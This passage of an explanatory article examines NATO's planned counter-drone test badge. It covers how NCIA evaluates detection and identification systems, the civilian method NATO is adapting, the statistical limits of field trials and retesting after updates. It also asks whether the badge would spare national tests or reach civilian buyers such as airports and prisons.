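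NATO's trials cover more than compatibility. In May 2026 NCIA assessed more than 60 systems at an exercise in the Netherlands. According to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), the criteria included how steadily a system follows a drone, how well it identifies one and whether the whole chain from sensor to weapon works. Where software identifies the drone, this is partly a test of AI behaviour. NCIA did not publish pass marks or say that companies had to take part to enter the marketplace.

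The method for the badge tests also covers behaviour. NATO is adapting it from a civilian European text, with help from Britain, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace*. The text is probably CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), which CEN says is not an official standard. It covers detection, tracking and identification in ten settings, including prisons, airports and land borders, and addresses weather, background clutter and how to record the test drone's true position. The draft did not cover stopping a drone, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EU standardisation committee issues draft C-UAS agreement for public comment*. NATO would therefore have to write its own test for an interceptor that chooses its target by camera, where an AI mistake could bring down a light aircraft.

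A field trial also has limits that a score out of ten could hide. Suppose testers fly 20 drones towards an airbase and the system detects them all. The army can then be 95 per cent confident that the system detects at least 86 per cent of such drones in those conditions. The same trial would show much less about false alarms. If the system mistakes a bird for a drone once a day on average, a two-hour trial has a 92 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. The airbase would get about 365 a year, and its guards might stop paying attention. A buyer needs to see the number of each kind of mistake as well as the score.

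The badge applies to the configuration that NATO tested, so a significant change will require a new test. Small updates may keep the badge, but in May members were still negotiating what counts as small. Palestini said that NATO aims to hold a test campaign about every six weeks, and that drone tactics changed every two to three weeks between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, tactics would change at least 26 times during an 18-month contract. Companies will have good reason to describe most of their updates as small to avoid retesting.

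### Whether approval would spare national tests

NATO wants members to buy products that carry a badge without doing their own evaluation first. That would help suppliers, who may now have to demonstrate the same system to one defence ministry after another. One technology company told Euronews (2025) that NATO's "stamp of approval" had helped it work with governments even before any badge existed.

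But NATO cannot make a member skip its own tests. Under the 2025 plan, governments are responsible for implementation and are to speed up recognition of one another's certification standards only "on a voluntary basis". In July 2026 NATO promised to help new suppliers through "existing regulatory frameworks, certification and accreditation pathways", so it evidently expects national approvals to continue. A British project would still need evidence that satisfied JSP 936, and any country would want to know whether a jammer interferes with its own radios.

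A badge is therefore likely to shorten national testing without replacing it. A supplier might skip the first demonstration and go straight to a short trial in local conditions. The effect would be greatest in small countries with no test range, where officials may rely on the badge alone. Those countries would then depend on a method and error limits that others had set.

Suppliers can also sell without the badge. NATO describes its marketplace as an addition to national ones, and the US Army runs a rival. In June 2026, representatives of at least nine allies, including Britain, France and Poland, attended the signing of a letter of intent to expand the American marketplace, according to *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies* (Chomsky, 2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wants buyers to see feedback from soldiers who have used each product. Such feedback is quick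 and reflects real conditions, but it misses drones that neither the soldiers nor the system noticed.

According to UK Defence Journal, NATO hopes the badge will become a de facto requirement for companies in its marketplace. It is not one yet, since the marketplace opened without any public award of a badge. That could change because allies plan to spend more than $40 billion on counter-drone systems over five years. If NATO admitted only products with a badge to its next competition, a company that refused the tests would risk losing large sales.

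### Whether it could reach civilian products

Airports, prisons and power stations face many of the same drones as armies. At least one company in the marketplace, Axon, is best known for selling equipment to police forces. A prison service that lacks its own testers could reasonably ask such a supplier for its NATO results. The alliance has encouraged members to set up some unclassified test sites, which would make the results easier to share with civilian customers.

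The badge would have no legal force in a civilian sale, because it is not a conformity assessment and gives a product no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The test conditions may also differ from those at a civilian site. A system that scored nine out of ten over a Latvian training area might do badly among an airport's metal hangars and passenger jets, and an airport can seldom jam signals or launch interceptors near occupied aircraft.

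For now, civilian testing influences military testing more than the reverse, since NATO is building its military test on a civilian method that covers airports and prisons. If NATO published its additions, civilian testers could use them too. A company that sells to both markets would then have a reason to run one set of detection tests for all its customers and add separate tests for weapons.
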